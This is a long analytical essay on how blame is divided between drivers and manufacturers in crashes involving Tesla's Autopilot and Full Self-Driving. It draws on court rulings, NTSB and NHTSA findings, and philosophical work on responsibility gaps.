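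Within days, a group of drivers crossed the United States in 57 hours, using Autopilot 96% of the time at speeds around 90 mph. Musk congratulated them on Twitter. The Legal Examiner reported that a Tesla spokesperson called it "so cool" that owners were using the technology, then repeated that drivers can't abdicate responsibility. Some of the press had already blamed drivers for the misuse, as in The Next Web's *Drivers are being idiots with Tesla's new autopilot features* (2015).

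Brown died in May 2016 when his Model S hit a truck crossing the highway. Tesla did not blame him outright in its first public statement about the crash, which appears in full in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016). Tesla wrote that "neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white side of the tractor trailer", then described the warnings drivers receive and their duty to keep their hands on the wheel.

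In the same statement, Tesla said the data was "unequivocal" that Autopilot with driver oversight was safer than manual driving. It cited one death in 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one in 94 million for all US vehicles. A single death is far too little data to support such a comparison, as a reader quoted by CleanTechnica noted at the time. Also in 2016, Tesla released a video of a car driving itself, in which it told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged, according to Marquette Law School.

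By 2021 Tesla was testing Full Self-Driving, a more ambitious system that also needed a supervisor. Mogg (2021) reported that Musk warned its testers about unknown issues and asked them to "please be paranoid".

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the Key Largo crash and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla responded that McGee "was solely at fault". It said he was speeding, his foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot, and he was rummaging for his phone without his eyes on the road. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla later asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that automakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

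The judge's pretrial opinion had cited different statements by Musk, who had said that Autopilot was safer than a human driver and that soon "having a human intervene will decrease safety". A driver who believed the second claim would have a reason not to intervene.

Musk then relaxed the driver's task. In December 2025, a user on X asked whether the latest version of Full Self-Driving allowed texting at the wheel, and Musk replied that it did, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in most US states, so his reply is no legal defense. But the traditional view relies on a clear agreement to watch the road, and a driver who texts after reading the reply can fairly say that the terms of that agreement have changed.

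### The statement after the Mountain View crash

On March 23, 2018, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died when his Tesla Model X, with Autopilot on, steered into a concrete highway divider in Mountain View, California. Over the next three weeks, Tesla increasingly blamed him for the crash.

Four days after the crash, Tesla said it had not yet retrieved the car's logs and blamed a damaged safety barrier for the severity of the crash. On March 30, after reading the logs, it said that Huang had received several hands-on warnings earlier in the drive. It also said that the car had not detected his hands for the last six seconds and that he had a clear view for about five seconds and 150 meters. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot was activated during fatal crash under investigation* reprints the March 30 post.

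After Huang's family hired a law firm, Tesla issued a statement, which Korosec (2018) quotes in full in *Tesla Blames Driver in Latest Fatal Model X Crash*. Tesla said that Huang had told his family Autopilot "was not reliable in that exact location" and had used it there anyway. It said the "only way" the crash could have happened was if he was not paying attention.

This is a tracing argument. If Huang knew the car went wrong at that spot, he could foresee the danger and had a particular reason to watch the road there. Tesla also seems to have been right that he was distracted, since Marquette Law School reports that he was playing a game on his phone.

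But his inattention was only part of the explanation. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash, but it probably also would not have happened if the car had stayed in its lane. Tesla's statement did not explain why the car left it. The NTSB eventually blamed both Autopilot and the driver, who relied on it too heavily, according to Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech* (2020).

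The warnings are also less damning than they sound. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in EEJournal, the last stretch on Autopilot lasted almost 19 minutes. The car gave two visual alerts and one audible alert during that time, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. In a March post, Tesla correctly said that the warnings came earlier in the drive. Its April statement said that the car had alerted Huang "several times" that day but not how long before the crash, and many readers would have pictured him ignoring an alarm as the car approached the divider.

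Tesla also argued that the "fundamental premise of both moral and legal liability is a broken promise", and that it had broken none because it had been clear about what drivers must do. As a general theory, this is wrong, because negligence rests on a duty of care, which people owe to strangers without promising them anything. If liability required a broken promise, a distracted driver would owe nothing to a pedestrian she had never met, and the best argument for blaming drivers would fail.

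The March post and the April statement also defended the technology. In March, Tesla wrote that someone driving a car with Autopilot hardware was 3.7 times less likely to be in a fatal accident. That figure covers cars with the hardware, whether or not Autopilot was on, and compares them with vehicles of every make and age. In April, Tesla warned that a "false impression that Autopilot is unsafe" would harm other people on the road. If Tesla's managers believed this, they may have seen blaming Huang as a way to save lives. Blaming him was also a way to protect the technology's reputation at the operator's expense, which is how Elish describes a moral crumple zone.

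### When the company that sets the task explains the failure

Critics can object that Tesla sets the terms of the supposed agreement, since it writes the instructions and decides how the car checks that drivers are following them. Tesla also has the logs after a crash, so it can publish the first detailed account of what the driver did wrong. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Carrier Management (2018) that she found the claim about Huang "shocking".

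Investigators have rules to limit this advantage. Companies that join an NTSB investigation agree not to release information without its approval. Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) reports that the NTSB removed Tesla from the Mountain View investigation for breaking that agreement. Tesla said it had already withdrawn because it could not accept keeping information from the public for more than a year.

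In the Key Largo case, Tesla told the victims' side that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) reports that the judge then sanctioned the company for violations she called "willful" and "deliberate".

A defender of the traditional view can accept all of this and still blame the drivers. A company with an interest in the answer may still be right, and other people can check its claims. In Key Largo, the best evidence against McGee came from McGee himself. Tesla quotes him as telling police, "I expect to be the driver and be responsible for this." The duty to look where one is going also existed before Tesla. Employers and licensing authorities set tasks and judge failures too, which is unfair mainly when people cannot reasonably do the task, and people can leave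 a phone alone.

A driver's agreement to watch the road is a good reason to blame her if she picks up her phone, but a poor one if her mind wanders. In the second case, the dispute is about whether ordinary people can do the task at all, and Tesla's assurance that drivers agreed to do it is not evidence that they can.

The driver's fault doesn't clear the manufacturer, either, because both can have been reckless. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. But McGee's share of the fault doesn't settle how badly Tesla behaved, which depends on what the company knew about drivers like him and what it did about them.

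## The view that makers answer for misuse they could foresee, despite warnings and agreements

Suppose the manager of a swimming pool puts one lifeguard on a twelve-hour shift with no breaks and has him sign a promise to watch the water at all times. In the eleventh hour his attention drifts and a swimmer drowns. The lifeguard may deserve some blame, but so does the manager, despite the signed promise, because she created a job that people were bound to fail at sooner or later.

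On the third view of blame, a car manufacturer is in the manager's position. It decides what the car handles, on which roads, and how the car checks that the driver is watching. A driver who ignores the instructions is misusing the car, but the law can require the maker to design for foreseeable misuse, which is misuse the maker could have expected.

### Who can prevent the failure most cheaply

A common principle in the economics of law is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. On any one trip that is usually the driver, because looking up takes almost no effort. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) notes that one of the victims' experts conceded that George McGee was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the Key Largo crash in the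 last five seconds.

By the end of 2023 Tesla had sold about two million cars with Autopilot in the United States. Nobody can keep that many drivers alert on every trip, but Tesla can change the software in all of the cars at once. Tesla could also foresee that drivers' attention would lapse. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that people have known since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to pay attention to boring tasks.

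Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, have tried to turn this argument into legal rules. Koopman and Widen, in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, propose that courts treat the automation as a "computer driver" and hold it to the standard of an attentive, unimpaired human. If the computer drives less carefully than such a person would, a jury could find it negligent. (Software can't pay damages, so in practice the bill would presumably go to the manufacturer.)

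Widen and Koopman's rules would also limit how far a person's carelessness can reduce the computer driver's liability. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, they worry that the complicated handovers between people and machines could otherwise give manufacturers an "overbroad liability shield". If a human driver steered into a highway divider for no reason, we would call it negligent. Widen and Koopman don't want the same maneuver to go unpunished just because a computer performed it while a person was supposed to be watching.

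JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) also points out that SAE's levels depend on what the manufacturer intended the system to do. A company that labels its system Level 2 has therefore also decided that the customer must supervise it.

Automakers hold the driver fully responsible because their systems need constant human oversight. In *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, Robertson (2024), a law professor, thinks they are probably wrong about current law and wrong in principle, since they worked hard in their marketing to make the public trust the automation.

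The NTSB reached a similar position by investigating crashes. After the 2016 crash that killed Joshua Brown, it recommended that manufacturers limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged. It sent the recommendations to six automakers, and Tesla did not respond. The NTSB cannot order anyone to comply. Tesla has since argued that NHTSA, which has power over manufacturers, rejected the recommendations.

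### Design defects and failures to warn

US product liability law varies from state to state, and Bloom applied Florida's. Victims there can prove a design defect in either of two ways. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. Both tests cover foreseeable misuse, so a manufacturer can't win just by showing that the customer broke the rules. The victim must also show that the defect was a substantial cause of the injury, though not necessarily the only or main cause.

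Failure to warn is a separate claim, in which the victim must show that the warning was inadequate and that this caused the injury. A manufacturer has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or already known to the user.

Because the claims are separate, a manufacturer can write a perfect warning and still lose over the design. A sticker on a lawnmower that tells people to keep their hands away from the blade works only if the user reads it and obeys it every time, while a handle that stops the blade when the user lets go protects even someone who never saw the sticker. If the handle is cheap, a manufacturer that relies on the sticker alone is accepting injuries it could easily have prevented.

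Courts haven't always reasoned this way. In the 1962 *Goldsmith* case, a court treated a warning in the equipment manual as a substitute for a guard on the autopilot switch. Warnings also matter somewhat to design claims, because they affect what an ordinary consumer expects. And sometimes a warning is all a manufacturer can offer, as with a kitchen knife, which has to be sharp.

### What drivers see and what they understand

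The owner's manual for McGee's 2019 Model S, which Tesla puts on the car's touchscreen, contained several pages of warnings about Autopilot. Tesla wrote that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, and that drivers should not use it where there might be pedestrians. Tesla also warned that the cruise control might not brake for some stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph, and that relying on it to avoid a collision could result in serious injury or death.

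Drivers see the consent screen only once, before they first use Autosteer. They have to park and enable it on the touchscreen, where Tesla tells them to do so only if they are willing to pay close attention and be ready to override it. Each time they switch it on after that, they get only the brief reminder to keep their hands on the wheel. If the car stops detecting their hands, it gives visual alerts and increasingly insistent chimes. In McGee's car, three warnings triggered a strikeout.

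McGee testified that he never looked at the manual, but he knew that the car was not self-driving and would not stop for signs or traffic lights. He thought of Autopilot as a copilot, and he mistakenly expected it to stop for a parked car if he wasn't watching. Reading the manual might not have helped, because he testified that he would probably have expected the car to stop anyway.

There is less evidence about other drivers. Tesla commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. If the same share of American owners believed this, they would have about 140,000 cars on US roads. German drivers may have seen different advertising, so this is only a rough guide. Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims, conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" or the "beta" message confused users. Their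 other expert, Alan Moore, had spoken to more than 50 Tesla customers who had received no training, but Bloom excluded his opinion on training because he could not explain what better training would have taught them.

Most drivers probably know that they are supposed to watch the road, but some seriously overestimate what the car can do. Better warnings might help the second group, but they would not help a driver who understands her duty but whose mind wanders anyway. This is one reason Koopman and others emphasize design so heavily.

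### How a court weighed the warnings and the misuse

Tesla asked Bloom to end the Key Largo case without a trial. In ruling on such a request, a judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find for the victims, and resolves doubts about the evidence in their favor. Her order of June 26, 2025 therefore decided which arguments were strong enough for a jury to hear, not whether Autopilot was defective.

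Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn, because every licensed driver knows that it is dangerous not to watch the road. Bloom instead asked whether it was obvious that relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was dangerous, and concluded that reasonable people could disagree. The name "Autopilot" suggested a more capable system, and Elon Musk had publicly claimed that it was already safer than human drivers. McGee's testimony also helped the victims. Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who knows that he is in charge but believes that his first mate can handle the ship.

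The danger of looking away for three seconds depends on what the car does then, and Tesla knew far more about that than its customers did. This is a reply to anyone who objects that the two dangers are nearly the same, because a driver relies on Autopilot to avoid a collision when she isn't watching.

Bloom then considered the warnings. Florida courts require a warning to mention the harm that can follow from misuse. The messages on the car's display told McGee what to do but not that he might kill someone if he didn't comply, so she considered them closer to instructions than to warnings. The manual did mention death, and she described its warnings as apparently clear and accurate. McGee hadn't read them, which in Florida would normally defeat a claim that they were inadequate. But a warning can also be defective because of where the manufacturer puts it, and Cummings testified that the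 electronic manual was hard to get to. Bloom left the jury to decide whether that was why McGee never read it.

The car's logs showed that the driver used Autopilot for 84% to 91% of his driving time and received a warning for inattention about every ten miles. After a strikeout, he turned it back on within two and a half minutes on average. Tesla cited this record as proof that the crash was his fault. The victims cited the same record to argue that Tesla could foresee his misuse, because its own system had logged every strikeout and kept letting him turn Autopilot back on.

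Moore proposed lengthening the wait after each strikeout to a week. Tesla replied that the strikeouts would have come at different times under that rule, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that day. Bloom found this persuasive but thought the jury should weigh it. She thought McGee would either have behaved better to avoid a suspension or have been suspended much of the time. She added that Tesla had since adopted such a policy.

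The victims' case about the road is stronger because it needs less guesswork. Despite the limits in Tesla's manual, the car let McGee use Autosteer on a two-lane county road with an intersection. The car could detect what kind of road it was on, and had capped its cruising speed at 45 mph because the road was not a highway (McGee overrode the cap with the accelerator). General Motors already restricted Super Cruise to suitable roads. Tesla answered that Super Cruise needed more safeguards because it was hands-free, and that the driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to decide when to use the system. Bloom pointed out that Tesla did not leave every such decision to drivers, since it blocked Autopilot when a door was open or a seatbelt was unfastened.

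Tesla's best argument on causation was that drivers dropped phones and ran that stop sign long before Autopilot existed. Cummings also admitted that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. Bloom held that it was enough for a jury to be able to find it more likely than not that a defect played a substantial part. The victims did not have to rule out with certainty that McGee would have used his phone anyway.

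She dismissed two claims, for a manufacturing defect and for negligent misrepresentation. But she let the victims seek punitive damages, because the NTSB had told Tesla to restrict where its system worked and a jury could find that Tesla could have done so and refused. Four months earlier, a Florida appeals court had ruled the other way in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*. According to *Driving Uncertainty*, that court gave Tesla credit for having "repeatedly warned" drivers in the manual against misuse. Bloom replied that the record in *Banner* was much less developed and lacked evidence that other manufacturers had avoided the danger. Courts can evidently view the same warnings differently depending on how much evidence they have about the alternatives.

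### Why the driver's agreement cannot bind a bystander

A contract binds only the people who make it. If a driver agrees to take responsibility for whatever her car does, that may affect how she and the manufacturer divide the damages, but it can't take away the rights of a pedestrian who never agreed to it. Nothing McGee accepted on a screen could have waived a claim on behalf of Naibel Benavides Leon.

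Bloom wrote that Tesla was correct not to argue that it owed bystanders no warning. Florida courts regularly let people sue over warnings that a manufacturer should have given to someone else. In *Lopez v. Southern Coatings* (1991), for example, a woman sued a paint manufacturer for not warning the painters at her workplace that mixing its paint could make people nearby ill.

Bystanders are still worse off than users in some respects. The court in *Lopez* also held that an inadequate warning can't have caused an injury if the person it was meant for never read the label. Under that rule, a bystander can lose a claim over an inadequate warning because someone else didn't read it. The misrepresentation claim in the Key Largo case similarly failed because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. A design defect claim avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on whether anyone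 read a warning or relied on the maker's statements.

### What the regulator found about Autopilot

After investigating Autopilot for more than two and a half years, NHTSA concluded in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) that Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with very permissive automation. This created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

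NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, often because data was missing or another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. Among 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, 82% of the drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

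These drivers passed Tesla's attentiveness checks even though they weren't watching the road. This counts against the claim that a driver who crashes must have defied the system.

NHTSA also called Tesla an "industry outlier". When a driver nudged the steering wheel, Autopilot resisted and then stopped steering, whereas the other systems the agency tested let her steer and then resumed. Penalizing a driver for touching the wheel seems a poor way to keep her involved. In another 111 of the crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on, and the car usually ran off the road.

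NHTSA's investigation doesn't show that Autopilot makes crashes more frequent. It examined how crashes happen, and the agency acknowledged that gaps in Tesla's data leave the true crash rate uncertain. Tesla mostly learns of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police report.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all of the roughly two million cars, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, the update added checks on drivers using Autosteer away from controlled-access highways and eventually suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla did not stop the system from working on roads it wasn't designed for.

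Within months, NHTSA had doubts about this remedy and opened a new inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), citing 20 crashes since the recall and its own preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. An opt-in is a strange feature in a safeguard against misuse, because the drivers who most need it are the least likely to turn it on. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost all the cars, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220, now have the update, so any remaining problem lies in the remedy itself rather than in owners who ignored the recall.

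NHTSA (2026) raised a different concern when it expanded its investigation of Full Self-Driving in March. It wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, the software failed to detect that its cameras couldn't see properly, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. An attentive driver might still have noticed the danger, but a manufacturer can't fairly blame a driver for taking over slowly if the alert came too late for anyone to respond.

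### The name "Autopilot" and the Mendoza case

At about 4 a.m. on February 18, 2023, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was traveling at about 70 mph when it hit a fire truck parked across a California highway to protect an earlier accident scene. The driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, died, and his brother Caleb was seriously injured. The family's lawsuit alleged that Tesla and Musk had misrepresented what Autopilot could do, which led the driver to trust it too much.

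In *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), Tesla asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California for judgment based on the written claims alone. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the claim that Tesla had concealed facts but let the misrepresentation claims go ahead. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the judge found the name "Autopilot" itself "plausibly misleading". He also held that the family could sue over Musk's public statements, including one that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver.

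This claim survived, while the similar one in Florida failed, largely because Mendoza was a driver who could have relied on what Tesla told him. Chhabria decided only that the allegations would amount to misrepresentation if they were true. No jury will decide whether they were, because Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms. It had also settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash involving Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

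Another court has read Musk's statements more generously. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the federal appeals court that covers California ruled for Tesla against investors who accused it of misleading them about its technology. The court noted Tesla's statement that a "fully attentive driver" was necessary, and took Musk to mean that a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it. The two rulings don't strictly conflict, because investors who study a company's statements are in a different position from someone buying a car. But they show that the outcome can depend heavily on whether a court reads the name and the boasts alone or together with the warnings.

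### The makers' answer

Manufacturers reply that no design can stop someone determined to misuse the product. According to Marquette Law School, Tesla owners wedged oranges and water bottles into their steering wheels to fool the sensor that checked for hands. Florida law does not require manufacturers to build the safest possible product or to insure the public against every foreseeable accident. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the jury sided with Tesla. The driver in that crash had been drinking.

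Few of the known cases involve tricking a sensor, though. McGee shifted into park and back into drive, which the car allowed. The drivers in the frontal crashes NHTSA investigated had passed Tesla's checks. Most of the misuse that worries regulators is ordinary inattention, which a manufacturer can reduce even if it can never eliminate it.

Restrictions also burden careful people. A driver who watches the road closely and likes using Autopilot on county roads would lose it there because of people like McGee. How much her loss should count depends on how useful the system is to her on those roads and how much danger it creates for everyone else.

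The law firm RumbergerKirk's *Autonomous Safety Technologies* raises the broader worry that if a manufacturer is liable for not protecting people from a driver's negligence, almost any crash could lead to a product liability lawsuit, since the victim can always name some technology that would have prevented it. Manufacturers would then pass on the cost or, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce fears, hold back systems that might save lives. The incentives are also unbalanced, because a manufacturer pays when its system contributes to a death but receives nothing from the strangers whose lives it saves.

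The strength of this objection depends on what the victims say the manufacturer should have done. In the Key Largo case, they argued among other things that the car should have braked for the parked vehicle or sounded an alarm. Tesla's expert tested a 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo to show that no car of that year could reliably do either in those conditions. Under the consumer-expectations test, the victims did not have to identify a car that could. If juries hold companies to whatever customers imagine a car can do, a cautious company might well delay a useful product, although it could also reduce the risk by promising less.

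The objection is much weaker against the other two measures the victims wanted, which were keeping Autopilot off unsuitable roads and suspending drivers who repeatedly ignored its warnings. General Motors was already selling a system that was kept off unsuitable roads, and Tesla later adopted suspensions while continuing to sell Autopilot.

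## The view that people escape blame by pointing at the machine

The views described so far disagree about how to divide blame between supervisors and manufacturers, but some philosophers worry that both will escape it. Suppose a clerk at a benefits office wrongly refuses a woman's claim and tells her that the computer rejected it. The company that built the software says the software only makes recommendations and the clerk decides. The woman has lost her income, and neither the clerk nor the company admits to making the decision.

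Perhaps the clerk or the company deserves the blame and is dodging it, or perhaps nobody had enough control over the decision to deserve any. Philosophers call the second possibility a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine causes harm for which no person seems properly responsible.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer tells the operator, usually in a manual, what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described and causes harm, the operator is responsible, because she knew what to expect and chose to use it. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

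Matthias thinks a person can be responsible only for what she controls, which requires that she know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. A machine that keeps learning while people use it undermines that control, because nobody can predict from a manual how it will later behave.

Suppose a vehicle on Mars photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that her method was sensible, that she implemented it correctly, and that the vehicle relied on records it made after landing. Matthias concludes that in a growing number of such cases nobody has enough control to be responsible.

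Some of these machines also learn by trial and error, so they are bound to make mistakes. In another of his examples, an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting.

Matthias considers having a human expert check the machine's work and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer, since people would use it in places that have no expert. If every machine could have an expert controlling it, he writes, nobody would need the machine. Many organizations have nevertheless appointed people to supervise their machines. If a supervisor can't really check the work, appointing her only gives people someone to blame and leaves the responsibility gap open. Some moral crumple zones may form this way.

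### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that using autonomous systems does not necessarily lead to a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

One reason to doubt the gap is that people are often responsible for harms they couldn't predict in detail. A man who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a playground can't know which child it will bite, but he is to blame if it bites one. He could foresee that kind of harm and could have kept the dog on a leash. The elevator's manufacturer can't predict who will get stuck on which floor, but it can foresee that someone will and program the elevator to fetch anyone who has waited five minutes.

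Matthias partly accepts this point. He agrees that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers, but adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. He also thinks it is unrealistic for society to give up learning machines. Even so, a company can usually test a particular product for longer or limit where it is used.

Some harms would remain that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for those. The same is true when a carefully inspected tree falls on a parked car. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, and strict liability can also compensate victims. Real gaps in blame therefore probably exist, but they are likely rarer than Matthias suggests. In many apparent gaps, someone made a careless decision earlier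 but is hard to identify.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote about this difficulty in 1996, eight years before Matthias's paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes her focus as accountability, or answerability, rather than legal liability alone. She identified four barriers to accountability and revisited them for machine learning in a 2022 paper with Cooper, Laufer and others.

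"Many hands" is the problem of assigning moral responsibility for something that many people contributed to. At Ford, for example, different people may have chosen the 65 mph rule for stationary cars, set the five-second timer for the driver's eyes and written the owner's manual. Each could say their own decision didn't kill anyone in San Antonio.

"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability when developers deny responsibility for errors by presenting them as unavoidable. Large programs always contain some errors, but that doesn't excuse a developer who skips a test or leaves in an error she knows about. "Ownership without liability" describes companies that own software and profit from it while denying responsibility for what it does.

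The remaining barrier is "blaming the computer", which means treating a computer as if it were a person who could take the blame. The excuse is tempting because it is often partly true, since a computer can cause harm even though it can't deserve blame for it. Operators can use this excuse as easily as manufacturers can, whereas the other barriers mostly protect the people who make and sell software. Some lawmakers have moved to bar the excuse in court, and in some experiments people blame machines more harshly than they blame humans.

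Nissenbaum discussed the Therac-25, Elish's example of a machine whose failures produced no crumple zone. The "Computer Mistake" headline did not blame the technicians, but it also left out the people who had written the software or failed to test it.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was traveling along a residential street in Katy, near Houston, where the speed limit is 30 mph. The street ends at an intersection where drivers must turn right, but the car went straight and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing Martha Avila, who was 76.

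The driver, Michael Butler, was making deliveries for DoorDash. According to court papers cited in Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), he told police the car was in Full Self-Driving mode and told paramedics it was on "Autopilot". He said he had changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out". Early coverage relied on his account. *Tesla in autopilot mode left roadway and crashed into home* (Hoyos, 2026) described "a rogue Tesla in Autopilot mode".

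Tesla's managers responded on X on June 22. Elon Musk wrote that the reports made no sense because Full Self-Driving "drives slowly through neighborhood streets". Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%, the car had reached 73 mph, and the pedal was still down after the crash. ABC News' *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026) quotes both posts.

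On July 15 the NTSB confirmed in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) that data from the car indicated Butler had engaged Full Self-Driving and then manually overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The findings were preliminary, and the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

By then prosecutors had charged Butler with manslaughter, on July 1. FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* gives a more detailed sequence from court records. Full Self-Driving had been on without incident in the minutes before the crash. It signaled left and began to turn. Then the accelerator went down, the steering wheel turned right, and the car headed for the cul-de-sac where Avila lived. Within six seconds the pedal was fully pressed. In mid-July Butler was in jail with bond set at $150,000, and Covering Katy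 News gave his next court date as August 10.

The driver's claim that Full Self-Driving was on was at least partly true, although he seems at first to be blaming the machine for something he did. He had been using it until moments before the crash. The claim would not have excused him in any case, because Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system.

Whether Butler deserves blame depends mainly on why the pedal went down. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) calls this the larger unknown. If he lost consciousness without warning, he is in much the same position as a driver who has a stroke at the wheel. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. The tests don't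 rule out an ordinary faint, though he denied having felt ill.

He may instead have meant to brake. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* gives a panicked press of the wrong pedal as the most likely explanation. That mistake could be careless, but manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk.

Prosecutors think the driver overrode the car's speed on purpose. They cite searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid", and court records allege that he had also used the accelerator to roll through a stop sign. This is decent evidence that he liked to make the car go faster, but much weaker evidence that he wanted to drive toward a house at 73 mph.

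### What Tesla might still have to answer for

Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued Tesla and Butler four days after the crash, alleging gross negligence and a failure to warn that Tesla's self-driving systems were defective. They are seeking more than $1 million plus punitive damages (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB's findings make their case harder to prove because they must connect a defect to a crash in which the driver's foot was on the accelerator.

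Blaming the machine may still have some merit. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* notes that when George McGee pressed the accelerator before the Key Largo crash, he overrode only Autopilot's cruise control. The steering, emergency braking and collision warnings still worked. If Full Self-Driving behaves the same way, which it may not, the word "overrode" makes the automation sound less involved than it was.

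Electrek adds that many owners keep a foot ready on the accelerator because Full Self-Driving hesitates at empty intersections. If so, Tesla could have foreseen that some would press it by mistake, and could perhaps have limited how much a car can accelerate on a residential street. Nobody has yet shown that this happened in Katy.

After the NTSB's report, some coverage erred in the other direction and overstated the findings against the driver. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) ran under a headline saying investigators had found that a human was steering. The preliminary report covers the accelerator but doesn't determine who or what was steering. Engadget wrote that the acceleration "disabled" Full Self-Driving, which also goes beyond the NTSB's finding. Elish expects early coverage to blame the operator, but in Katy it blamed the car first and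 shifted to the driver within a month.

### Who holds the crash data

Tesla could correct the early reports because it had the data. When Elluswamy posted the accelerator reading, the family's lawyer, Ryan Zehl, told ABC News that his side had none of the data and would have to request it. Police obtained their copy after Butler agreed to let them download it.

In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman explains that after a crash, a Tesla sends the company data such as whether Autopilot was on, whether the driver moved the steering wheel and whether the brakes were engaged. The driver usually has only her memory, and she may have been unconscious or distracted. If she says the car accelerated by itself, the logs may be the only way to find out whether her foot was on the pedal. The data can therefore clear or incriminate the driver, and the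 manufacturer often sees it first.

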